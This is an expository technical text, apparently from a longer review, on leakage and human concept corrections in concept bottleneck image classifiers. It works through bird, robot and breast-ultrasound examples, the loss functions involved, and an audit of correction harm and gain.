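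Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to keep the extra information but control where it sits. Each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ has a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions hold. Sufficiency requires the residuals, taken together as $R$, to hold all the information about the label that the image contains and the concepts lack:

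$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localisation requires the correctable part to remain useful:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The left side is what $\bar{C}_i$ adds for a label predictor that already has everything else in the bottleneck. It should match what the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

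Suppose there are four equally common species, two with black wings and two without, and that every photograph is clear enough to identify the bird. Wing colour narrows the choice to two species, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If $R$ records which of the two it is, sufficiency and localisation both hold, because $R$ and wing colour each supply one bit that the other lacks. If $R$ records the species itself, sufficiency still holds, but localisation fails because wing colour adds no information. The label predictor can then ignore any correction to the wing colour.

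To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It measures the model's error on the label after an oracle has set every concept to its true value. For a model with unnamed values $z(x)$, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[L_Y\big(f(c, z(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The term is closely related to independent training, where the label predictor also learns from true concepts, but here the predictor receives the unnamed values too.

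A short derivation connects this loss to sufficiency. After the corrections, the label predictor's input consists of the true concepts $C$ and the residual $R$. If $L_Y$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and the label predictor makes the best possible use of its input, the remaining loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data determine the first term on the right, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, which is the one that matters for sufficiency. The second term cannot exceed $I(Y; X \mid C)$ because the network computes $R$ from the image.

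The derivation does not establish localisation. In the example with four species, the loss can reach zero whether $R$ records the missing bit or the whole answer. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that localisation is not guaranteed, but suggests that training will favour it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the label predictor can read wing colour from the value the oracle enters, the encoder does not need to store it in the residual as well.

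This hypothesis is plausible, but the loss may not be enough on its own. One of the further tests used SUN Attributes, a scene photograph dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. With so few examples, the model could use the unnamed values to memorise the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore also trained versions that randomly switched off 75% of those values at each step, to discourage memorisation and push the label predictor towards the named concepts.

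### What the loss changed

The model with 500 unnamed values used this loss with a weight of 5. Espinosa Zarlenga chose that weight based on how well the model responded to corrections on validation data. For comparison, the model with minimal leakage used independent training and only the 22 concepts.

| Measure | 22 concepts | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before correction | 47.61% | 73.31% |
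| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Top-five weights shared with the 22-concept model | 4.45 (a second training run) | 4.31 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a photograph with a concept receives a higher activation than one without it, so random guessing would score 50%. By this measure, the two models detected the named concepts about equally well, and the extra inputs did not make the displayed values noticeably less accurate.

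The unnamed values contribute more to the higher species accuracy than the new loss does. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) had already tested several models on a version of CUB with a quarter of the concepts. An ordinary network reached 71.42%, and a hybrid model without this loss reached 72.13%. A jointly trained concept model with no unnamed values reached 56.46%, so the comparison with 47.61% exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by leaving those values out.

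The loss mainly changed how the model responded to corrections. As an oracle corrected the 22 concepts, the large hybrid model's accuracy rose substantially with the loss but did not improve without it. When Espinosa Zarlenga restored all 112 concepts, the large hybrid improved with corrections even without the loss, though less than the independently trained model did. Missing concepts therefore seem to be a large part of the problem.

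The last row of the table compares the label predictors' weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both models. The average was 4.31, about the same as the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the 22-concept model. Without the new loss, the average was 2.01. Two random sets of five from 22 concepts would share about 1.1 by chance.

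Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses the concepts much as the 22-concept model does. The result supports the narrower claim that the named concepts have similar relative importance in the two label predictors, but it does not show that those concepts drive most of the hybrid model's decisions.

The unnamed values have no fixed scale. A network could make one of them ten times larger and divide its weight by ten, which would lower its place in a ranking of weights without changing any prediction. There are also 500 of them. A ranking of individual weights would put five concepts that each add 2 to a species' score above 500 unnamed values that each add 0.05, even though the concepts contribute 10 in total and the unnamed values contribute 25.

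### A network with no concept loss

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary classifier and picked 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer, one for each concept. The training objective did not reward those neurons for predicting the concepts, but it did include the loss with all concepts corrected. This loss penalised the network if it still gave the wrong species after the 22 neurons were overwritten with the true concept values.

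The resulting network became more accurate when an oracle set those neurons at test time. The neurons' own values also came to match the concepts fairly well, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that training finds the simpler solution and keeps each concept where corrections occur.

The network had no concept-prediction loss, but it used concept labels throughout training because the oracle used them to overwrite the neurons. The label predictor could learn how to respond when the oracle wrote 1 for "black wing" without the encoder learning to detect black wings equally well. The network's ROC-AUC was about 13 points lower than the hybrid model's, which was trained with the ordinary concept loss, so a good response to corrections is a poor guide to whether the uncorrected values are accurate.

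Laguna and colleagues also made ordinary networks correctable. They trained a separate probe to read concepts from a finished network's internal activations, then changed the activations until the probe gave the desired values. Fine-tuning the network for this purpose made the corrections more effective. Both approaches let developers make a network respond usefully to corrections even if it was not designed to explain its decisions through concepts.

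### What a response to correction reveals

Espinosa Zarlenga treats intervenability as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. The test can expose some failures, because a model is not using its concepts if changing them never changes its answers. But a model may respond to a corrected concept even if its original answer depended mostly on other information.

Suppose a model computes a score for "crow" as $s = 2a + 4z - 3$, where $a$ is the activation for "black wing" and $z$ is an unnamed value. For one photograph of a crow, $a = 0.3$ and $z = 0.9$. The logistic function turns the score of 1.2 into a probability of 0.77. A birdwatcher sees that the wing is black and sets $a$ to 1, which raises the probability to 0.93, as it should. But if the birdwatcher had set $a$ to 0, the probability would still have been 0.65, because the unnamed value was high enough for the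 model to favour "crow" whatever the wing's colour.

The hybrid bird model also keeps using its unnamed values after corrections. Once an oracle had corrected several concepts, the hybrid model was more accurate than the 22-concept model with every concept corrected, so it must have been using information that the 22 concepts do not contain. This improves accuracy, but a user who sees only the concepts cannot reconstruct the decision.

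Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this limitation affects any model with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not, that a partial explanation can still be useful, and that the alternative is a much less accurate model that explains no more. This reply conflates two kinds of incompleteness. The 22 concepts do not fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they do fully explain the 22-concept model's prediction, because anyone with the activations and weights can recalculate the scores. In the hybrid model, they would also need 500 unnamed numbers.

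Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that critics must define interpretability before anyone can test their claim that leakage makes models less interpretable. This is a fair complaint about some of the literature, but researchers can directly test whether a decision depends on its displayed concepts. Debot and Marra's test measures this dependence by cutting off the unnamed channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues propose a metric for how far predictions rely on a side channel.

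The bird model allows an even simpler check because its label predictor is a weighted sum. For each photograph, a designer could calculate how much of the score difference between the top two species comes from the 22 concepts and how much from the 500 unnamed values. A user who saw that split beside the concepts would know when the displayed reasons had little to do with the choice. The published overlap between the weights cannot be used to work this out.

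### Reducing leakage

Other researchers have continued trying to remove leakage, with some success. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train models to maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta I(X;C).$$

Here $Z$ is the network's internal representation before the concept layer, and $C$ is the layer of predicted concepts. The first two terms reward concepts that fit the representation and help predict the label. The last term penalises concepts for carrying information about the image, with strength $\beta$. Galliamov and colleagues report that their models leaked less and responded to corrections more strongly and predictably.

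The penalty did not necessarily lower accuracy. On CUB, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained model with graded concept values, and from 64.4% to about 69% for an independently trained model with binary values. Results were mixed on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, where the independently trained binary model's accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.3% or 83.4%, depending on the version of the penalty.

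Moreau and colleagues instead put a version of the task-leakage measure directly into the training loss. They square the difference between how much information the predicted concept and the true concept carry about the label, so the loss also penalizes activations that carry too little. This matters because a penalty on information alone could make a concept less useful as well as less leaky.

These results count against the idea that extra information in concept values is generally harmless. They do not refute Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues only that an accurate model needs some leakage when important concepts are missing. A better penalty cannot recover "scales" from concepts that contain no information about scales. Even with the penalty, none of Galliamov and colleagues' CUB models exceeded 78% accuracy, while their ordinary network reached 91.9%.

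Where the extra information is stored may matter more than how much there is. If it is stored in the activation for "black wing", a correction overwrites it. Espinosa Zarlenga's results on AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts illustrate this. Before correction, a jointly trained model with one number per concept and the new loss was more accurate than an independently trained one, but its accuracy fell when the oracle began correcting concepts. The hybrid model stores the extra information in separate values that corrections leave unchanged.

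### When the photographs change

Information that survives a correction can also be wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CUB photographs, changing up to 10% of the colour values in each image to their maximum or minimum. An expert might still recognise the bird's features in such an image, so corrections should be particularly useful here.

This experiment compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a residual model built on an already trained network. The oracle had all 112 concepts.

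| Model | Photographs | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | Clean | 70.97% | 97.98% |
| Ordinary concept model | Noisy | 14.43% | 97.98% |
| Residual model | Clean | 71.84% | 88.13% |
| Residual model | Noisy | 4.26% | 50.30% |

Once every concept was corrected, the ordinary model was equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs because its label predictor no longer received anything from the image. The residual model's label predictor still received the unnamed values, which the noise had pushed outside the range seen in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. As a result, an expert could enter every concept correctly and still get the wrong species about half the time.

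The ordinary model reached 97.98% largely because CUB's annotations are species-level. But the residual model received the same species-level information and could not make full use of it, so the comparison still shows a serious problem.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. When a person has supplied the true values of some concepts, the model should do at least as well as the best predictor that knows only those values. Formally,

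$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat{P}(y \mid x, c_S)\big] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[P(y \mid c_S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $\hat{P}$ is the probability the corrected model gives to the true label. The inequality should hold for any test distribution, including noisy images. In other words, the image may add to what the expert has said, but it should not make the model do worse than if it had ignored the image and relied on the expert alone.

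Some later models update the residual after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, MixCEM, reduces its influence when the model is unsure about a concept. It represents "present" by a fixed vector $\bar{c}_i^+$, shared by all images, plus a residual vector $r_i^+(x)$ computed from the image:

$$c_i^+ = \bar{c}_i^+ + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^+(x).$$

The vector for "absent" works the same way. If the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$ is 0.5, its entropy $H$ is one bit and the residual disappears. At 0.99, the entropy is about 0.08 bits and 92% of the residual remains. This method relies on unfamiliar images making the model less certain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that they usually did, and adjusted the probabilities after training to better reflect the model's true uncertainty.

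MixCEM's training also includes a loss for predicting the label from the true concepts and fixed vectors alone. This is stricter than $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which always lets the label predictor use the residual. MixCEM therefore has to learn to predict the label without the residual, which the hybrid bird model does not have to do.

On noisy images from the reduced AwA2 set, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate after corrections than a concept embedding model. It usually met the proposed minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and for a few corrections on a set of celebrity faces. Those datasets have noisy concept labels, which may explain the failures. MixCEM is itself leaky, so these results support both the case for controlled leakage and the warning against uncontrolled leakage.

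They do not make the bird model with 500 unnamed values safe under noise, because it has no mechanism to reduce the influence of those values when an image is unfamiliar. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside concerns about distribution shifts and misleading shortcuts as legitimate but not specific to concept models. However, these concerns directly affect whether a correction will work once a classifier is in use.

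MixCEM's protection is also incomplete. When the model makes a confident mistake on an unfamiliar image, it keeps most of the residual. And if noise makes a feature unrecognisable even to an expert, nobody can supply the correction, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that some harmful information may still reach the label predictor.

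## Correcting some concepts and leaving others wrong

The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga added to the hybrid bird model measures the model's error after an oracle has corrected every concept. Few people will correct them all. A radiologist is more likely to correct two or three and leave the rest, including some that are wrong. The label predictor then combines the corrected values with the encoder's remaining mistakes, and its prediction can be worse than if nobody had corrected anything.

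### Two errors that cancel

The invented breast-lesion model with the score $3a + b - 2$ can fail in this way. Suppose a lesion is malignant, with an irregular margin ($a = 1$) and a parallel orientation ($b = 0$). The encoder outputs $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, which is too low for the margin and far too high for the orientation. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a loss that is low when the model gives the true label a high probability.

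| Concepts corrected | Score | Probability of malignancy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Orientation only | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Margin only | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The inflated orientation value had been making up for the low margin value, so a radiologist who corrects only the orientation gets a wrong diagnosis.

Verghese and colleagues define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

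$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the average loss after an oracle has corrected the concepts in $S$, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average loss with no corrections. The corrections are harmful if $\eta(S)$ is positive. Harm is partial if $S$ leaves out at least one listed concept, and full, or endpoint, if $S$ contains them all. As with intervenability, the average can hide many answers that get worse.

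They also evaluate whole paths, which are orders in which someone might correct the concepts one by one. A path is harmful if the average loss at some intermediate point is higher than it was before any correction. If the lesion above were the entire dataset, the path that starts with the orientation would be harmful, but the one that starts with the margin would not. Its second step raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.31, but the loss never exceeds the original 0.64.

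### How a true value can move an error

In the lesion example, correcting both concepts helps. But if a model has a residual, correcting every listed concept can still hurt. Espinosa Zarlenga proposed that leakage is benign if the residual supplies what the concepts lack (sufficiency) and each concept's own value remains useful (localisation). Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that corrections can fail to help even when both conditions hold.

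Their counterexample has one listed concept $C$ and one hidden factor $U$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is $Y = C + bU$, with $b > 1$. The encoder's prediction $\hat{C}$ is wrong with probability $p$. The residual $Z$ stores the hidden factor indirectly, as 1 if $U$ differs from $\hat{C}$ and 0 if they match.

The label predictor recovers $U$ by comparing $Z$ with the concept value it receives. While that value is $\hat{C}$, the comparison always gives the right $U$, even if $\hat{C}$ is wrong, so the answer is off by only 1. When the oracle replaces a wrong $\hat{C}$ with the true $C$, the residual stays the same. The label predictor now compares $Z$ with the wrong reference and gets $U$ backwards, so the answer is off by $b$. For $b = 3$, the cases in which the encoder was wrong are:

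| True concept | Hidden factor | True label | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The correction removes the error in the concept but creates a larger one in the hidden factor. If the encoder is wrong 10% of the time, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and in general it rises from $p$ to $b^2p$, where $p$ is the encoder's error rate.

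A better label predictor could do little about this. Once $C$ has overwritten $\hat{C}$, the bottleneck contains no information about whether the encoder had made a mistake, so even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of $b^2p(1-p)$, or 0.81 here. A model that kept the old prediction alongside the corrected one could recover both $C$ and $U$ exactly. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes another possible remedy, which is to update the residual whenever someone corrects a concept.

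The theorem states that harm can be arbitrarily large while localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This unbounded harm is less alarming than it sounds, because it shrinks relative to the label's variance as the encoder's errors become rarer. The proof makes these errors rarer to bring the example closer to sufficiency, then increases the harm by increasing $b$, which also increases the label's variance. The harm is $(b^2-1)p$ and the variance is $(1+b^2)/4$, so the harm is always less than $4p$ times the variance.

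The theorem still shows that the two conditions are not enough to make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the concept representations alone could ensure that corrections are safe, since the result also depends on the label predictor.

### Training on partly corrected concepts

Training can mix true and predicted concept values. Concept embedding models already did this in a simple way, by setting a random quarter of the concepts to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) objected in *Learning to Receive Help* that this procedure penalises a wrong label equally no matter how many concepts have been corrected, so it doesn't specifically train the model to improve with more corrections.

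Their alternative, IntCEM, simulates a series of corrections at each training step. It starts by setting a random group of concepts to their true values, then does the same for up to six more, one at a time. A part of the network called the policy selects each of these additional concepts. The policy learns to imitate an oracle that is given the right label and picks the concept whose true value would most raise that label's probability. At test time, the policy selects concepts without the label.

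If $\ell_0$ is the loss on the label at the start of the series and $\ell_T$ is the loss after $T$ further corrections, the label part of the training loss is

$$\frac{\ell_0 + \gamma^T \ell_T}{1 + \gamma^T}.$$

With the usual setting of $\gamma = 1.1$, an error after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as an error at the start.

On CUB, IntCEM was slightly less accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model before correction (78.0% against 79.0%), but it gained about 10% when an oracle corrected a random quarter of the concepts. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts outperformed the ordinary model, even when an oracle that knew the label chose which concepts to correct in the ordinary model.

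The greater responsiveness had drawbacks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in IntCEM than in the models they compared it with, and found that it responded more strongly to adversarial corrections as well as honest ones. Putting more weight on the policy also made the displayed concepts less accurate, with concept ROC-AUC on CUB falling from 93.4% to 89.6%. The loss covers only the two ends of each series, so it doesn't directly penalise a dip in between. It also rewards low losses at both ends without requiring the second to be lower than the first.

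### A penalty on harmful steps

Verghese and colleagues penalise the dips themselves. Their penalty takes a set $S$ of already corrected concepts, corrects one more concept $i$, and charges the model for any increase in loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big].$$

In the lesion example, correcting the orientation first would incur a penalty of 0.53, and correcting the margin first would incur none. If no step raised the loss, no partial or full correction could be harmful. The penalty is stricter than the definition of harm because it applies to each training image separately, so it also discourages steps that help on average but hurt some images.

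Fifty concepts allow about $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ different steps, far too many to check. The researchers sample five steps for each batch of training images, spread evenly between early and late corrections. Sampling more than five brought little benefit.

They also block the penalty's gradients at the predicted concepts. Gradients determine how training adjusts each part of the network, so the penalty can still change the residual and the label predictor but cannot directly change the encoder's concept predictions. Without this block, training could lower the penalty by making those predictions worse. In malignant lesions, for instance, the encoder could underestimate every sign of malignancy, so that any later correction would look helpful. In the synthetic experiments, concept errors increased significantly when the researchers removed the block.

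The residual and the label predictor can still reduce the penalty in unhelpful ways. Lai and colleagues later found that a model can show less harm simply because it responds less to corrections.

### How often partial corrections hurt

Verghese and colleagues first used synthetic data with five listed concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. Five concepts give only 32 possible sets of corrections and 120 orders, so the researchers could test every one. With neither the fully corrected loss nor the penalty, 84% of paths were harmful. The fully corrected loss made the endpoint better than the start on average, but partial harm persisted. Adding the penalty reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone did less to reduce endpoint harm, so they recommend using both.

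Endpoint harm and the share of harmful paths both increased as the label depended more on the hidden concepts, but the largest partial harm did not. A more complete list of concepts may therefore make harmful paths rarer without reducing the largest partial harm.

For CUB, they built 80 sets of 50 attributes and trained three hybrid models on each set, all with 32 unnamed values. Fifty concepts can be corrected in too many orders to test them all, so they sampled 512 orders and used the same ones for every model. In models trained without either added loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. Training with the fully corrected loss changed this to a decrease of 0.0019, but most paths still passed through a state that was worse than the start.

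| Measure | Fully corrected loss | Fully corrected loss and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful paths | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, average over concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy before correction | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Squared error of the concept values | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The model with neither loss had an accuracy of 77.94% and a concept error of 0.1410. It therefore displayed the most accurate concepts of the three models, but correcting them did the most damage at the endpoint.

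The share of harmful paths overstates the practical problem. A path counts as harmful if any of its 49 intermediate states raises the average loss by more than 0.00000001. The largest increase from a partial correction, 0.0054, lowers the typical probability of the right species by only about half a per cent of its value. The drop may be much larger than this average for some birds.

The benefit at the endpoint is just as small. Entering 50 true values lowers the loss by 0.0019, which means the typical probability of the right species rises by about 0.2% of its value. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid bird model gained far more from 22 concepts. The annotations may partly explain the difference. Verghese and colleagues used CUB's original labels for each photograph instead of the majority vote for the species, so the values from their oracle did not gradually identify the species.

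The original labels are also noisy, so some of the "true" corrections must have replaced a right value with a wrong one, which may explain some of the measured harm. Repeating the test on a small set of carefully checked photographs would help separate annotation errors from model failures.

Correcting concepts in random order can also leave a bird with two incompatible wing colours partway through, a combination absent from the label predictor's training data. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that such implausible states may cause some of the harm from partial correction, and that people would choose concepts less randomly. Correcting related attributes together, as Koh and colleagues did, would avoid many of these states.

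### A route that no longer works

Correcting only some concepts can also lower accuracy because of the way a model handles corrections. ECBM, one of the models in *Measuring What Matters*, predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, and afterwards from its concept values, including any that are still wrong. On the synthetic robots, its accuracy was 87.3% without corrections, 85.0% after an oracle had corrected at most one concept per robot, and 91.0% when the oracle could correct them all.

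The same benchmark shows that a correction can be harmless because it has no effect. Developers sometimes constrain a label predictor to match expert knowledge, for example by requiring that a symptom never lower the predicted risk. In the robot task, having knees makes a robot less likely to belong to the class Glorps. The researchers imposed the plausible but mistaken constraint that knees could not make that class less likely, and training set the weight on knees to zero.

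An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Training accuracy was 91.5% with the constraint and 93.0% without it. Before corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one on the test robots, because the detector could not recognise knees in the small images and the constraint kept its guesses from affecting the answer. But correcting every concept improved the constrained model by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

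Knees mattered so much because they were the concept that most often needed correction, so the constraint had removed the most useful way for a person to help. The simulated expert and the language model in the benchmark were both correct about 80% of the time overall, but the language model was correct on knees only half the time. When the researchers replaced only its answers on knees with the expert's, accuracy after at most one correction per robot rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, almost the same as with the expert's answers on every concept.

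A developer who measured only harm would have approved the constraint, because changing a concept with zero weight can never make an answer worse. The developer would have found the problem by testing how much correcting each concept improves the answer.

### What the harm reveals about the first explanation

A true correction can worsen an answer without the model being at fault. Some malignant lesions have smooth margins. If the encoder mistakes such a margin for an irregular one, correcting the mistake should lower the predicted probability of malignancy, because a smooth margin is evidence of a benign lesion. The new answer is worse for this patient but better supported by what the scan shows.

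Harm averaged over many cases is stronger evidence of a defect than harm in a single case. If the label predictor makes the best possible use of the values it receives, replacing a predicted concept with the true one can raise the average loss only if the predicted value held useful information that the true concept and the other inputs lack. Average harm therefore suggests either this kind of leakage or a label predictor that handles partly corrected inputs badly.

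*Measuring What Matters* includes a test that helps tell these apart. The researchers "corrected" concepts by rounding the model's own answers to present or absent. This keeps the model's answer for each concept but removes whatever else the original value contained. The table gives the change in an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy on the robots that received corrections. In the last two rows, the labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

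| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule that generated the labels | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Listed by annotators, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Written by a language model, labelled by CLIP | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |

With the automatically labelled concepts, most or all of the damage came from replacing the original score, whatever the new value was, which points to leakage.

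The researchers found similar damage on real photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images, the accuracy of a model with CLIP-labelled concepts fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two true corrections, then recovered to 68.8% once the oracle had corrected every concept. The accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' annotations rose from 69.0% to 83.8%. On 25 CUB species, correcting every concept cut the accuracy of a model with CLIP-labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%.

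Errors that cancel create a different problem for the explanation. In the lesion example, the model did base its answer on the displayed concepts, and anyone with the weights could have reproduced the score. But one of its reasons was false, and the right diagnosis depended on it. The penalty on harmful steps does not address this directly, because it trains the label predictor to tolerate corrections, while only the other losses train the encoder.

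Given the malignant lesion and its label, any program that keeps only the concept edits that improve the answer would reject the true orientation, because entering it raises the loss from 0.64 to 1.17. The explanation would still show a non-parallel orientation that the lesion does not have.

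## An audit of concept corrections in breast ultrasound

A model can avoid harm from corrections by ignoring them, as the robot classifier did when it gave knees no weight. With this in mind, Lai and colleagues tested several training methods meant to make corrections safer, including Verghese and colleagues' penalty on harmful steps. Their clinical tests used breast ultrasound, where radiologists already work with named concepts.

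Radiologists describe breast lesions in a standard vocabulary, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). According to *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist locates and measures the lesion, describes features such as its shape and margin, and then assigns a risk category that guides the choice between follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. The margin seems to matter most. When Zhong and colleagues retrained their system without it, the ROC-AUC for malignancy fell from 0.824 to 0.781, a larger drop than from removing any other feature.

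Ultrasound images are hard to read, and experts often describe the same lesion differently, so the "true" value that an oracle enters is itself a judgement. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists independently described 620 lesions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the margin but only 0.31 for posterior features, the brightening or shadow behind a lesion.

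Bunnell and colleagues also tested two strengths of correction. For a wrong concept, a small correction set the probability of the right value to 0.51, and a large one set it to 0.99. In a model with a linear label predictor and no residual, small corrections raised the ROC-AUC for cancer from 0.863 to 0.885, but large ones lowered it to 0.839. Large corrections may have hurt because the label predictor was trained on the encoder's graded outputs, few of which were near 0 or 1. In another version, which had one extra unnamed input, small corrections left the ROC-AUC unchanged at 0.875, so making them would have wasted the radiologist's time.

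### Less harm without better corrections

Suppose one correction lowers a model's loss by 0.30 and another raises it by 0.10. Averaged over the two, the gain is 0.15 and the harm is 0.05, so corrections lower the loss by 0.10. A second model that starts from the same predictions but responds half as strongly to corrections would have a gain of roughly 0.075 and a harm of roughly 0.025, for a net benefit of about 0.05. Measuring only harm would make the second model look twice as safe, even though correcting it is only about half as useful.

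These figures are rough because the loss does not change in proportion to the model's score. The loss is a convex function of the score, so halving a change in the score removes at least half of any rise in the loss and at most half of any fall. A weaker response can therefore be better. In the invented lesion model with the score $3a + b - 2$, correcting the malignant lesion's margin alone lowered the loss by 0.505, while correcting its orientation alone raised it by 0.527. If the score had changed half as much, the fall would have been 0.331 and the rise 0.239. The two corrections would then have lowered the loss on average, whereas at full strength they raised it.

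Harm can also be lower because a model's predictions were worse to begin with. For example, a model whose average loss rises from 0.50 before any correction to 0.52 after a partial one has a harm of 0.02. A model with a loss of 0.60 at both points has zero harm, even though its predictions are worse throughout.

### How the audit works

Lai and colleagues give both models the same corrections on the same images. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in loss that a correction causes, they average the rises and the falls separately:

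$$\mathcal{H} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \Delta\ell)\big], \qquad \mathcal{G} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, -\Delta\ell)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the harm and $\mathcal{G}$ is the useful gain. The average loss after correction equals the loss before it plus $\mathcal{H}$ minus $\mathcal{G}$. Verghese and colleagues use the word "harm" for the net change, $\mathcal{H} - \mathcal{G}$.

The next step deals with the starting predictions. One option is to give both models the same start, by taking the change in score that each model makes after a correction and adding it to one model's uncorrected score. Any remaining difference then comes from how the models respond. The other option is to keep each model's own start and split the difference in harm between models $A$ and $B$:

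$$\text{harm}_A - \text{harm}_B = (\text{after}_A - \text{after}_B) - (\text{before}_A - \text{before}_B).$$

Harm here is the average loss after correction ("after") minus the average loss before it ("before"). Model $A$ can have lower harm because its corrected predictions are better or because its uncorrected ones are worse.

The last step checks whether a method merely makes the model respond less. Let $b$ be the uncorrected score and $D_j$ the change in score from correcting concept $j$. A rescaled model uses

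$$z = b + \beta \sum_{j \in S} D_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of corrected concepts. With $\beta = 0.5$, every correction moves the score half as far. The researchers choose a $\beta$ for each model on separate data, so that both cause the same average harm there, and then compare the two on held-out images. If the differences disappear, a weaker response is enough to explain the method's lower harm. They also try a separate $\beta$ for each concept. The rescaled models serve only as a comparison, and Lai and colleagues do not propose using them in a clinic.

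### Worst-case training on three image sources

The images came from two public datasets, BUSI and BUS-BRA, and a private hospital collection of 250 images. For the public images, a radiologist and a sonographer independently recorded six fields: shape, margin, orientation, posterior features, echo pattern and calcifications. A more senior reader settled their disagreements. None of the three saw the pathology results or the model's predictions, so they could not copy the diagnosis into the concept labels. This makes the corrections more realistic than those based on CUB's majority vote.

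The researchers trained concept embedding models in two ways, both of which calculate the loss on each training image after different sets of corrections. Average-case training minimises the mean of these losses, while worst-case training minimises the largest. A cautious developer might well prefer worst-case training because it targets the corrections that give the worst results.

The audit covered 336 models, one for each combination of seven sets of training sources (each source alone, each pair and all three together), two training methods, four splits of the data and six random seeds. It tested every model on all three sources, using all 62 ways of correcting between one and five of the six fields.

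Starting from the average-case model's predictions, worst-case training lowered the harm in all 21 comparisons, but it lowered the useful gain more each time. The table shows the three comparisons in which training and test images came from the same source. Values are in nats, and a rise of 0.01 nat lowers the typical probability of the right diagnosis by about 1% of its value.

| Source | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Rise in loss after correction |
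|---|---|---|---|
| Private images | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.009 |
| BUSI | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.034 |

On BUS-BRA, worst-case training reduced harm by about 39%, from 0.101 to 0.062, and useful gain by about 33%, from 0.219 to 0.146. Although harm fell by a slightly larger percentage, the difference between gain and harm still shrank because gain started at more than twice the level of harm.

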